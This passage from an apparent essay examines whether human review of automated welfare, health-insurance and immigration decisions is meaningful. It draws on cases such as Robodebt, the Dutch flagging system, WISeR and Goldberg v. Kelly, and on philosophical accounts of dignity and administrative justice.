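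This is a real risk because, according to the Administrative Fairness Lab, earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. The department says the trial operates under its existing safeguards and equality standards. It could test the model by mixing some randomly chosen claims into those it sends to officials, without telling them which ones the model selected. This would show whether the model finds more errors than random selection does, which errors it misses, and whether some groups face more reviews than their error rates justify.

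Computer Weekly reports on a different DWP tool, which matches people claiming a disability-related benefit with medical profiles. An official reviews each case, but the DWP admits in its risk assessment that the official's decision could become less meaningful if staff simply accept the suggested match. In the Universal Credit trial, even an official who doesn't simply accept the model's output cannot review a claim that the model never selected.

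#### Checking treatment in Medicare

WISeR is a programme in Medicare, the US public health insurance system mainly for people aged 65 and over. Since 1 January 2026, contractors in six states have used AI to check whether certain treatments that doctors order meet Medicare's rules. They may check before the treatment or before Medicare pays for it. When the agency that runs Medicare announced the programme in 2025, it said that licensed clinicians, not software, would decide whether to refuse a request.

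Software can speed up an approval, but someone with medical training has to examine a refusal. This arrangement is sensible because a refusal is more likely to harm the patient. A clinician can also recognise an unusual medical reason for a treatment, provided that it appears in the records the doctor sent.

The contractors receive a share of the money Medicare saves when it does not pay for a treatment. In a simplified example, a contractor that keeps 10% would earn $600 if its clinician refuses a $6,000 procedure and nothing if the clinician approves it. The clinician may receive none of that $600 and may judge each case honestly, but the contractor chooses the clinicians, sets their workload, decides how much time they have, and earns more if they refuse more.

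An automated system wrongly refused food stamps and other help to Robert Austin, a father in Texas, who telephoned repeatedly without reaching anyone who could explain the refusal. Steiger argues that Medicare has now built in the same helplessness. The comparison goes beyond the evidence, because a clinician who must confirm each refusal might prevent that. Medicare could find out by publishing how often clinicians reject a refusal that the software suggests, and by having doctors whom the contractors do not pay re-examine a random sample. Appeal figures would not be enough, because they leave out patients who give up after the first letter.

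### Patterns of failure

These cases are a biased sample. Nobody holds a Royal Commission into a benefits office whose officers quietly telephone claimants and correct the errors, so the cases cannot show how often human review fails. They can show what to check, because the same weaknesses appear in different countries and with different software:

| Weakness | Where it appeared | How to look for it elsewhere |
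|---|---|---|
| The reviewer does not know why the case arrived | Dutch flags, and the Robodebt debts that reached Baker | Ask a reviewer to explain a real case using only what is on the screen |
| The reviewer sees the error but cannot correct it | Taylor's emails, and calls that staff could not stop | Cancel a test case and see whether the letters, calls and deductions stop too |
| There are too many cases to examine | Robodebt's 20,000 notices a week | Multiply the cases by the time a proper check takes, then compare the total with paid hours |
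| The affected person has to disprove the result | Robodebt and, according to claimants, MiDAS | Follow a case in which nobody replies |
| Software chooses the cases before a person looks | The Dutch system and the DWP trial | Compare the selected cases with a random sample |
| Officials must apply a faulty rule | Income averaging, and full repayment after small mistakes | Find out who can suspend the rule for everyone |

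High caseloads and a reversed burden of proof tend to occur together. An agency that cannot examine all its cases needs some way to close the rest, and the easiest is to treat a failure to respond as an admission. Steiger describes Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana who lost her benefits because she missed an appointment while she was in hospital. She won her appeal in 2009, the day after she died.

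A 1988 American law on computer matching addresses part of this problem. Steiger notes that it bars agencies from cutting off benefits because of a match unless they first verify the match and let the person respond. He adds that such protections have little effect unless someone sues, and the people who most need them are often least able to sue. Agencies must therefore design the process so that the software cannot issue a bill or stop benefits until an official has entered what they checked.

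Reviewers can do little unless they know the reasons for a decision and have the authority to change it. Taylor knew what was wrong but could not stop it. A Dutch official who could have cleared a family did not know why the software had flagged it. Smaller obstacles can also weaken review. The Home Office's IPIC tool, for example, requires officials to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one.

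Adding reviewers does least to fix the last weakness in the table, because each reviewer sees one case at a time. If ten officers in the housing benefit office each discover that late holiday pay has caused a wrongful stop, they can restore ten people's benefit. The match will produce the same error next month unless one of them can report it to somebody with the power to switch it off. The office also needs to find everyone whose benefit it has already stopped for the same reason.

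## Judging review by human dignity

Suppose the benefits office finds every payment it stopped because of late holiday pay and repays everyone within a week. The woman may still object that an agency took her rent money and nobody spoke to her about it. Green notes that policymakers often appeal to human dignity when they require oversight, but rarely cite evidence that oversight promotes it. Collecting such evidence requires knowing what makes an official decision respect dignity, and philosophers and courts disagree about that.

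### What dignity could mean

Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that people must treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never *merely* as a means. On this view, the agency may use claimants' records to protect public money as long as it also takes the claimants' own interests seriously. It would break Kant's rule if it stopped someone's benefit because taking away their rent money is the quickest way to make them send in a payslip. The rule does not require a person to make the decision. Aziz Huq, who argued against a right to a human decision in a 2020 article, points out that philosophers interpret the rule in very different ways.

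German constitutional lawyers turned Kant's idea into the "object formula". As the legal scholar Günter Dürig stated it in the 1950s, the state violates dignity when it degrades a person to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court used this idea to strike down a provision that let the military shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances. The court reasoned that the state would have treated the passengers "as objects and at the same time deprived of their rights", in Huq's translation.

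In 1969, the court wrote that the state may not register and catalogue someone's whole personality as if taking an inventory of a thing, but it upheld the household survey at issue. A year later, it warned that the object formula can only indicate a direction, because the law often makes people comply whether or not it suits them. A tax bill treats someone as an amount owed, yet few people think every tax bill violates dignity. So the formula alone can't settle whether software may calculate a benefit.

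The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron treats dignity as a legal status. Societies once reserved high rank for nobles, whose word counted and whom officials could not treat as they pleased. Waldron argues that modern law gives that rank to everyone. Part of having that rank is being heard. An official applying a rule to a person, unlike one deciding what to do about a derelict house, has to consider how that person sees the facts and the rule.

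Waldron's account seems more relevant to algorithms than Huq suggests. Huq doubts that it has much to do with them because it is mainly about rejecting social ranks, but a fraud score also ranks people. If an agency makes high scorers prove their innocence through a web form and simply pays everyone else, it gives the two groups a different standing.

The last account holds that dignity depends on recognition by another person. The idea goes back to Hegel, and the philosopher Axel Honneth has developed it in recent decades. If respect must come from a person, even a perfectly correct machine cannot supply it. *AI-infused decisions* (de Groot, 2019), a blog post about explanations, describes dignity as mutual, so that someone who denies humane treatment to another person also loses some of her own dignity. The official's dignity is therefore at stake too. An officer who approves 400 stops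 without reading them has treated the claimants badly, and the office has used the officer merely to press a button.

### Judging a case on its own merits

The accounts explain why the woman might have a grievance, but not why a human decision would address it. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, offers one reason based on what he calls individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. A fraud model can only generalise from earlier cases, and a hand-coded rule fixes in advance which facts count. Binns concludes that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice.

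*The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) makes a related argument about courts. Courts have traditionally trusted their picture of a person because someone has carefully examined that person, whereas a predictive algorithm's authority rests on what is true of a population. Geddes considers the two incompatible. If the woman says she took two weeks of work to pay for a funeral, a model can estimate how often people with similar records turn out to be dishonest, but the office cannot use that estimate to decide whether the funeral should matter.

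Huq objects that people generalise too, and that good judgment often depends on it. A caseworker who hears about late holiday pay believes the story partly because other claimants have told similar ones. Software can also take in evidence about an individual, such as a payslip, while a person may rely on a stereotype. Huq's other objection is that the law often sets a closed list of relevant facts. Where it does, telling a human about an unexpected fact cannot change the result.

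The second objection is right about closed rules. If a fee depends only on floor area, an official who hears a moving story must still charge the same fee. The first objection weakens Binns's argument but does not defeat it. Even if people often generalise, the argument requires only that a person can notice a fact nobody planned for and judge whether it should count. Language models make this harder to defend in one respect, because a model that reads the woman's letter can also notice the funeral. Binns's argument must then rest on the claim that a person should decide how much the funeral matters. Huq largely accepts this claim, because he thinks machines are not suited to decisions with an ethical component.

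#### Evidence about her and evidence about people like her

Huq also discusses an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend walking past believes it because she sees it. If the screen turns out not to be blue, the friend's mistake needs an explanation, such as poor eyesight, but the owner's does not.

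A fraud score gives an agency statistical evidence. Suppose that nine in ten claimants with a score above 80 have hidden income. If an official stops a woman's benefit because of her score and she turns out to be the tenth, the official can dismiss the error as one that was expected in some cases. An official who had relied on her payslip could not dismiss a mistake that way, because the payslip is evidence about her in particular.

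Huq grants that this difference may matter when the state blames someone for a past act, but says that governments currently use machine learning mostly to make predictions. That is less true of benefit agencies than of bail courts. An accusation that someone hid wages in March is about the past, and in Michigan such accusations led to deductions from people's pay. Huq's concession therefore covers many of the decisions in which errors do the most harm.

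#### What Binns concedes

Binns himself notes that individual justice can conflict with consistency and non-discrimination, and that it can be unequally distributed. An officer who makes an exception for one claimant because of a funeral may refuse it to the next. If an office reviews only some of its cases and uses software to select them, that selection also determines who gets individual justice.

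### A decision-maker who could be in her place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, look for a reason to keep human judges that would survive even if machines became better at the job. They expect the usual defence, that people catch errors which machines miss, to wear thin as the technology improves. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

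1. In a democracy, citizens are equals who govern themselves.
2. People who judge others should therefore be open to the same kind of judgment, so that the roles could always be swapped.
3. A juror who might one day be a defendant decides with the thought "there but for the grace of God go I".
4. A machine cannot stand trial, so it cannot judge in this way.

They conclude that courts will be ready for robot judges when there are robot defendants.

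Their main example is the criminal jury, and the argument fits some other decisions better than others. A benefits officer could lose her job and have to claim housing benefit, so she can see the woman's position as one she might end up in herself. A visa officer cannot need a visa for his own country. An official in a secure post could become poor in theory but may be very unlikely to in practice, and the argument does not ensure that such an official thinks about the claimant at all.

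Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that being able to swap roles is valuable because it serves further ends, which an AI judge might achieve in another way. For instance, human judges may need to remember that they could be judged themselves, so that they aren't careless or cruel. A system without resentments or a social class might not need that safeguard, though it would need others.

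Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) answer in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody can automate it even in principle. Huq had already argued that mercy is a poor foundation for a right because it is a gift that nobody is entitled to. The woman could reply that she is claiming only a decision by someone capable of mercy, not mercy itself. That claim is coherent, but it depends on the official's powers. If the rules require the official to stop benefits whenever a declaration is late, she will lose the money however sorry the official feels for her.

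### The right to be an exception

Both arguments so far rely on something that people have and machines lack. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, base theirs on how data-driven rules work. A rule that software learns from data can do well on average and still be wrong for some people. Adding one person to the training data may change the rule completely, and each version has its own exceptions, which are often unpredictable. So when a decision could do serious harm, the decision-maker should not presume that the rule suits the person.

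Cen and Raghavan want decision-makers to weigh how much the decision takes account of the individual, how uncertain it is, and how much harm it could do. Similarly, a doctor whose new patient resembles many earlier ones can treat the patient as the average of those people, or first check whether this patient is unusual.

Suppose a fraud model is right about 95 of every 100 people it flags. Each of them may be one of the five it got wrong. That possibility hardly matters if the office only wants to send a reminder to declare all income, but it is a reason to get more information about each person before stopping their rent money. Unlike a right to have wrong data corrected, this right doesn't require anyone to prove that the model made a mistake in their case. It also doesn't prohibit the use of such models.

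One difficulty is that everyone might be an exception, including the 95. Huq raises it with a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and she got help only when a conscientious official looked into the result. Huq replies that if agencies offer human review to people like her, people the software rightly refused, whom he calls "Elizabeth Taylors", will ask for it too. Those who ask may be wealthier or better informed, and the reviewer cannot easily tell honest stories from invented ones. Giving a benefit to the wrong person may also deprive someone in need of that money.

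This is a serious problem for a right that people have to invoke. It is less serious if the office itself applies the three considerations before every harmful decision, because people then don't need the confidence to complain. The office still needs enough staff to separate true accounts from false ones.

Cen and Raghavan's argument does not strictly require a human reviewer. Software that detected when its result was uncertain and requested a payslip before stopping a benefit would partly respect the right. Their argument supports human review mainly where nobody has collected the missing information in a form that software can use, or where someone has to judge how much harm is acceptable. It also concerns rules learned from data, although Robodebt, which relied on averaged tax data, shows that a rule written by a person can make just as little allowance for exceptions.

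### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq considers four possible grounds for the right: accuracy, the affected person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, how the state reaches its decision, and wider effects on society. He finds that none justifies a general right.

On accuracy, he cites a study of people facing domestic violence charges, in which 20% of those whom judges released reoffended. The study estimated that decisions based on machine predictions could have halved that rate. He also cites studies in which probation officers made risk assessments less accurate by overriding them. The Dane County trial supports the opposite conclusion, so accuracy alone favours neither side.

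Huq's other example is federal sentencing. In 2005, the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more discretion. Differences between judges' sentences then grew, and in some places almost doubled. One study found that a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge could receive a sentence six months longer. Some studies also found that racial disparities increased. The example involves discretion rather than machine learning, but it shows the risk of letting each officer in an office decide which funerals count.

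Huq suggests that many people would keep more of their dignity with an impersonal machine that does not judge them. Defenders of the right to a human decision assume that a human decision shows more respect than a machine's. But in a busy welfare office or criminal court, the human may glance at someone, rank them and move on. A powerful stranger hears about the person's failings and may dislike them for a bad reason, and other people may find out. Huq also doubts that human decisions are easier to understand, since a criminal court can confuse a defendant without legal training as much as an algorithm could.

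This is a good argument against making everyone face an official, but a weaker one against letting people choose to. A woman ashamed of her debts could send her payslip through a website, while another who can't explain her case in a form could phone an official. Huq gives no figures on how many people would prefer each option, and elsewhere he relies on individuals invoking the right themselves.

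Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce, instead of a right to a human decision. He would have agencies audit the software and improve it for everyone. Robodebt is evidence for his view, because tribunals rejected individual debts without stopping the scheme. But those rulings were also some of the earliest evidence that the whole scheme was unlawful, so individual review can prompt the repairs Huq wants.

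### Officials who demean people

Officials have long treated people badly without any software, so human contact alone does not protect dignity. In January 1963, Alameda County in California sent social workers to the homes of welfare recipients early on a Sunday morning to look for unauthorised men, whose presence could cost a family its benefits. The social workers worked in pairs, waking women and searching their beds, closets and bathrooms.

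One of the county's social workers, Benny Parrish, refused to take part because he thought the searches were illegal. The county fired him, and in 1967 the California Supreme Court ruled in his favour. The case supports both sides, because it shows that officials can demean people more thoroughly than a wage match could, and also that an official can refuse, as Colleen Taylor tried to do in Australia.

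Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the argument that machines must be an improvement because people decide so badly. They hold that it oversimplifies both human and machine decision-making, and that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This seems right as far as it goes. We can't tell from the failings of the Alameda searches whether a fraud score would have treated the same women better, because the county could have used the score to choose which homes to search.

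A more demanding version of the objection compares good machine treatment with bad human treatment. Suppose the software's decision is accurate, its letter explains the reasons clearly, and anyone can challenge it. Does it matter that no person made it? The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq's article, endorses the idea that people should insist on better decisions, whether from humans or machines, and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade.

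Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, reaches a similar conclusion about European law. He finds that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has failed to achieve any of its aims, from accurate decisions to individual dignity. He wants the law to foster human agency through other mechanisms, because a human in the loop can no longer achieve this alone. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for one such mechanism, an individual right to contest AI decisions modelled on due process, in addition to rules that govern whole systems.

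Shifting the emphasis from the decision to the challenge helps, because people can use a right to contest even where the original review was nominal. But someone or something has to decide the challenge, and if a second program does, the woman is again explaining herself to software. On Kant's account, that might be acceptable if the program really took her reasons into account, but on the recognition account it would be unacceptable however accurate the program was. Better software can't resolve the disagreement between Huq and his opponents, which is largely about whether a program may decide the challenge.

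### Whether people feel dehumanised by machine decisions

Researchers can at least ask people how they feel about decisions made by machines. Green writes that people see algorithms as less fair and find it dehumanising to be evaluated by them, citing two studies from 2018. In one, Min Kyung Lee asked people to imagine that either a manager or an algorithm had made a decision at work. They rated the two as equally fair and trustworthy at assigning and scheduling work, but rated the algorithm lower for hiring and performance reviews, where some described being judged by a machine as dehumanising.

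The other study, by Binns and colleagues, used invented decisions about matters such as loans and promotions. Nineteen people took part in a laboratory study, and 325 and 65 people took part in two online experiments. Some objected to the indignity of a system that treats a person as a percentage, and some thought it unfair to base an important decision on past data at all. But participants applied much the same standards of justice to algorithms as people apply to officials. The type of explanation affected their ratings only when they saw several types and could compare them.

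Other results are more favourable to machines. In 2020, Araujo and colleagues gave 958 people in the Netherlands scenarios about media, health and justice. Participants were worried about automated decisions in general, but they often rated a specific AI decision as highly as a human expert's, or higher.

In 2022, Bankins and colleagues measured how respected people felt, which is closer to dignity. They described personnel decisions to participants and varied whether a person or an AI had made them and whether the news was good or bad. Participants generally felt more respected when a person had decided. They also felt more respected when the news was good, and on some measures they preferred a favourable decision from an AI to an unfavourable one from a person.

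Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* uses the phrase "human-AI fairness gap" for research in which people see human judges as fairer than AI judges. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found such a gap in two experiments published in 2022. The gap had more to do with how accurate and thorough the decision seemed than with human warmth, and it narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand. The recognition account has trouble explaining this narrowing, since it would predict that a hearing before a machine hardly counts as a hearing.

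Being heard also matters to people when humans make the decisions. Huq describes research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, which finds that people who think officials treated them fairly are more willing to comply afterwards. He adds that other researchers have recently challenged the evidence for this effect.

These experiments are weak evidence about a benefits office because participants imagined most of the decisions and none of them lost rent money. The experiments also predate the language models that now hold long conversations, so we can infer little from them about how a claimant would feel after explaining a hospital stay to one. She might feel heard, or feel cheated when she learned that she had been talking to a language model.

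Dignity also involves more than how people feel. On Waldron's account, review by a friendly officer who cannot cancel a stop would fail, however respected the claimant felt, because nothing the claimant said could change the outcome. Feelings matter more on the recognition account, but even there a person can be fooled into feeling recognized.

An office that surveys its claimants should report the results separately for people who kept their benefit and people who lost it. Suppose it continues nine claims for every one it stops, and 90% of those who kept their benefit feel respected but only 40% of those who lost it do. The overall figure is 85%, which obscures the low rate among the people for whom the review mattered most. Bankins and colleagues' results suggest that some gap will appear even if the officers treat everyone alike, so the office should compare people who lost their benefit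 with a hearing to those who lost it without one.

### Five questions about dignity

The accounts disagree about why the woman has a grievance, but they can still help an auditor to check whether a review respects her. The following questions can be answered from records, interviews and test cases:

| Question | Who supports it most strongly | What a "no" looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Can the person address someone? | Waldron and the recognition account | A web form, and no way to reach an official |
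| Can facts outside the file change the outcome? | Binns, Cen and Raghavan, and Waldron | The officer hears about the funeral but may use only the wage figures |
| Are the reasons ones the person can answer? | Kant and Waldron | "Your risk score was 83" |
| Does someone answer for the decision? | The recognition account, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson | Each office sends her to another |
| Does this happen before serious harm? | Kant, the object formula, and Cen and Raghavan | The officer telephones after the landlord has evicted her |

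*Addressing someone* means that a claimant can reach a person who can understand what she says. Huq's point about shame is a reason to keep this optional. An auditor can test access by trying to reach an officer as a claimant would, without using an internal phone number.

The second question is about power as much as information. Huq is right that the question has no use where the law bases the decision only on a fixed set of facts and the agency has recorded those facts correctly. In the woman's case, the agency hasn't recorded them correctly, because the payroll entry does not show what the payment was for. Even under a strict rule, a person can claim that the agency has the wrong facts.

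A person can answer a reason only if it is specific enough to dispute, such as a named payroll entry rather than a risk score. Kant's account supports requiring such reasons if treating someone as an end means acting on reasons that one could defend to her. De Groot adds that a right to an explanation does little for people who can't use one. A clear letter in a language the recipient can't read would not give her reasons she can answer.

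#### Reasons without a reasoner

A plan in Nevada shows why we must ask who answers for a decision as well as what reasons are given for it. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the state's employment department wanted to use a generative AI tool in unemployment benefit disputes to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. The tool would read the hearing transcript and the documents, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would then sign or revise the ruling.

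A claimant might receive a well-written ruling that mentions her evidence and gives reasons she can dispute. But a referee who had not been at the hearing could not check the ruling against the transcript in five minutes, because an hour of speech is about 9,000 words and most people would need at least half an hour to read it. A referee who had been there might remember enough to notice a mistake. The department would investigate any disagreement between the referee and the tool, which gives referees a reason to agree with it, as with the Home Office's IPIC tool.

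If somebody later asked the referee why she had believed the employer and not the claimant, the honest answer might be that the software had written it that way. The written reasons would address the actual case, but they would not have been anyone's reasons before she signed.

*Answering for the decision* therefore means being able to explain and defend it, not just having a name on the letter. An auditor could test whether officers can do this for a few decisions they signed. In the AlgoSoc workshop, the participants who played developers, reviewers and affected people each felt that they had little control over the system and assumed that the others had more. The roles were invented, so this is only weak evidence about real offices, but if everyone in an office thinks this way, nobody there can answer the woman.

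The accounts of dignity give more varied reasons for asking *Before serious harm* than for any other question. Stopping the rent money to see whether she objects uses her hardship as a tool, which Kant's rule forbids. Cen and Raghavan would say that the risk of harm is a reason to look more carefully first. The German Constitutional Court also linked the object formula to timing when it wrote in 1959 that a person should not be the mere object of court proceedings and should have a say before a decision that affects their rights. What counts as serious has to depend on the person, because a month without the benefit may only inconvenience someone with savings but could end the tenancy of someone who has none.

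A conversational program could do well on some of these questions. It could consider the payslip, change the result and give specific reasons, all before the benefit stops. It would leave open whether the woman had addressed *someone* and whether anyone would answer for the decision. An office that finds Huq persuasive may accept that if the program's decisions are accurate and there is a good way to contest them, but an office that accepts the recognition account can't.

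The questions matter more in some cases than in others. For a fee of twelve euros that follows from a published scale, a clear bill and a telephone number are probably enough. The answers also do not add up to a score, because four good ones do not make up for stopping a payment before anyone has looked at the file.

### A silent but careful review of the file

The accounts disagree most clearly about an officer who reviews a case carefully but speaks to nobody. Suppose the officer spends thirty minutes on the woman's file. She opens the payroll entry, reads the letters, considers the hospital stay, and decides that the benefit should stop because the wages were real and the declaration was late. She signs a letter that gives specific reasons. The woman first learns of any of this when the letter arrives, two weeks before the next payment is due.

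By Binns's argument, the officer deserves a good deal of credit because she judged this case rather than a class of cases. She also does by Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's, because she could one day be a claimant herself. Cen and Raghavan would probably be satisfied if she had looked for signs that the woman was an exception and found enough evidence to rule that out. It is less clear how Kant would judge the review. The officer took the woman's interests seriously but could only guess what they were, because there was nothing about the funeral in the file.

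On Waldron's account, the officer's review falls short. She may have been fair, but she treated the woman as a subject for study and not as someone with her own view of the matter. A letter the woman had written earlier would help if the officer read it as her side of the story. A letter inviting the woman to respond before the decision would help more. On the recognition account, even that might not be enough, because the two never met as people who had to answer to each other. Followers of that account could disagree about this, since people can recognise each other in writing.

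Huq would instead ask whether these thirty minutes reduced the number of wrong decisions. If they did not, he would rather spend the money on the software.

The disagreement matters less if the officer finds that the wages were late holiday pay and lets the payments continue, because the woman then loses nothing. But before the office stops a payment, it has a practical reason to follow Waldron's account, even if it prefers another, because the officer could have learned about the funeral only by asking her.

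## Judging review by administrative justice

If the office stops the woman's benefit without asking her anything, she may have a legal complaint as well as a moral one. A judge will check whether the right official decided, whether that official heard her first and found out enough, and whether the reasons in the letter are the real ones. If not, the judge can cancel the decision without trying to settle what dignity means.

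### Three ideas of a just decision

In *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), the American legal scholar Jerry Mashaw studied how the US Social Security Administration decided disability claims. He defined administrative justice as the qualities of a decision process that give people grounds for accepting its decisions. He found that critics of the programme used three different models of administrative justice.

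Under the model he called bureaucratic rationality, a just decision applies the rules accurately at a reasonable cost. The reviewer's job is quality control. In the woman's case, the reviewer checks the payroll entry, and the office judges the reviewer by the share of errors caught and the cost of each correction. If a better data feed would correct more errors for the same money, a supporter of this model would buy the feed instead.

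In professional treatment, the reviewer acts like a doctor or social worker, using training and judgement to meet a client's needs. On learning that the woman had been in hospital, such a reviewer might also help her to claim sick pay or ask the landlord for more time. An officer who can only press "stop" or "continue" cannot provide this kind of help, however accurate the choice.

Mashaw's remaining model, moral judgment, resembles a trial. The agency claims that the woman hid her wages, she claims that they were late holiday pay, and someone neutral hears both sides. Under this model, the reviewer must be independent of the team that proposed the stop.

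Mashaw thought each model made sense but that they compete. An officer devoted to the woman's welfare is not neutral between her and the agency, and a full hearing may cost more than the errors it prevents. For the disability programme, he leaned towards bureaucratic rationality with good internal supervision. Judges developed most of the legal standards that follow, so the standards suit a trial much better than a clinic, and an office could meet all of them without helping anyone.

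### A hearing before the money stops

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the constitutional guarantee of due process requires a hearing before officials stop someone's welfare payments. New York City already had human review. A caseworker had to discuss any doubts with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree to stop the payments. If the recipient asked within seven days, a higher official reviewed the file and read the recipient's written statement.

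The Court found this inadequate, even though the review involved three people who all had some power to prevent the stop. It objected that recipients could not appear in person before the official who decided, give evidence orally or question witnesses. Many could not write well enough to make their case. The Court also could not rely on caseworkers to present the recipient's side, since they had usually gathered the evidence against the recipient. *Goldberg* also requires an impartial decision-maker, who must rely only on the rules and the evidence from the hearing and must give reasons. An officer who approves a stop in thirty seconds and leaves the rest to an appeal breaches nearly all of these requirements.

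Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to require a prior hearing for disability benefits, which do not depend on financial need. It told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error, how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government. Housing benefit depends on financial need, so it is closer to the benefits in *Goldberg*.

This weighing makes the detection rate relevant to constitutional law. Suppose that thirty-minute reviews of 10,000 cases take 5,000 hours and prevent 285 wrongful stops. Each prevented stop then takes about 17.5 hours, or €700 if an officer's hour costs €40. A judge might well think this a fair price for keeping someone housed. Nominal review can cost more for each wrongful stop it prevents. If officers spend only thirty seconds on each case and prevent two wrongful stops, they use 83 hours in all, but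 more than 41 hours per prevented stop.

Danielle Citron applied these ideas to software in "Technological Due Process" (2008). She described a benefits system in Colorado in which programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules. A hearing officer who assumes that the software's rules are correct will apply the wrong rule even after listening politely to the claimant. Citron wanted systems to record which facts and rules produced each result, so that people would know what to dispute. She also wanted hearing officers to learn about automation bias and to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's output. The Home Office's IPIC tool creates the opposite incentive, because officials must give reasons only when they disagree with it. Citron added that investigating a faulty rule may cost too much to justify for one claimant's case, but correcting it helps everyone to whom the rule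 applies.

The woman's situation closely resembles an English case, *Balajigari* (2019). The Home Office had refused settlement to migrants who had declared higher earnings in their immigration applications than in their tax returns. The Court of Appeal accepted that such a gap could make officials suspicious. But it held that if they suspected dishonesty, they had to tell the applicant and consider the response before deciding. An officer who treats two different wage figures as proof of fraud skips that step.

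### Reasons that somebody actually had

In *AI and Public Law*, a 2025 lecture to government lawyers, the UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales explains that English law places no general duty on public bodies to give reasons. His views in the lecture are not binding. A statute may impose the duty, and courts add it where fairness requires. In *Doody*, a case about how long prisoners with life sentences had to serve, the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary must show "how his mind is working". A reviewer who approved a stop without thinking about it has no reasoning to show.

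The reviewer could still invent a reason later. Sales notes that judges resist reasons that officials produce only after a challenge, and thinks they should be equally wary when software was involved. Yet he thinks courts should be more open to later explanations of automated decisions, because producing reasons on the spot could slow a system down. This seems too generous for simple software. The program that stopped the woman's benefit could easily have printed the payroll entry in the letter. The concession is easier to understand for a black-box model, but a later explanation may be only an estimate of what the model did. Sales wants particular care where the official accountable for the system cannot explain its result.

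The EU Court of Justice set a more specific standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which requires an organisation to explain the procedure it actually applied. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different outcome.

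A benefits office could do that by writing, "Without the payroll entry of 1,400 euros for March, your benefit would have continued." The woman then knows what to dispute. An officer who sees only a fraud score of 83 and writes "inconsistent information" gives her a reason, but not the actual reason her benefit stopped. The judgment covers only solely automated decisions, including those with nominal review. Where an official takes a real part in the decision, she depends mainly on national law on giving reasons, which in England may not help her.

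### Surrendering the decision

When a statute gives an official discretion, the official has to use it, but may still have a policy. In *British Oxygen* (1971), a government department refused investment grants for any item that cost less than £25, and the company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the policy because officials may follow a rule if they are willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A benefits office with discretion may therefore program a rule about late declarations, so long as an officer will consider a claimant's reason for being late, such as a hospital stay. If the software has no field for that reason and the officer may not go outside the software, the office has fettered its discretion.

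A decision can be unlawful even when the right official signs it, if that official let someone else make it. In *Lavender* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig for gravel under farmland because the agriculture minister objected, and his policy was to refuse whenever that minister did. The court quashed the refusal because he had let the agriculture minister make his decision. Human review is nominal in the same way if the reviewer's policy is to refuse whenever a fraud score flags a case.

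Sales thinks that software may often have to be limited to flagging issues for an official to examine. He would accept its use in discretionary decisions if officials can show meaningful oversight. He describes such oversight in almost the same words that European data protection regulators use to decide whether a decision is solely automated. Nominal review triggers extra safeguards under data protection law, but it can make the decision itself unlawful under the rule against surrendering discretion.

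Reviewers can also have too much discretion. Sales points out that English courts sometimes hold an authority to its published policy, because people are entitled to consistent treatment.

### When no official reached a conclusion

In 2014 an officer of the Australian Taxation Office entered details into a template, and a computer produced a letter to a taxpayer named Pintarich. According to the letter, a payment of about A$839,000 by the end of January would include the interest on his debt. He paid on time, but the tax office then told him he still owed the interest.

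In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three judges in the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office, holding that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of that conclusion. No official had actually concluded that Pintarich need not pay the interest, so the letter he received was not a decision to waive it. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that automated systems were making the old expectation of a mental process outdated, and that authorities should not be able to disown what they had plainly communicated.

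On the majority's view, nominal review may produce no decision, because an officer who approves forty stops in twenty minutes may not have reached a conclusion about any of them. The woman could argue that nobody has lawfully stopped her benefit. But the office could reply that, without a decision, a court has nothing to review, and it could refuse to honour any letter that favoured her. An agency would then gain by reviewing cases less carefully, which is a good reason to prefer Kerr's view.

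Legislators can specify whether a computer's output counts as a decision. Australian social security law, for example, treats a decision by an approved computer program as the decision of the department's head. Where a statute doesn't address this, Sales expects English courts to decide case by case. He warns that a minister's implied power to act through officials may not extend to software, so an authority that automates decisions should check that it has the power to do so.

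### Finding out enough

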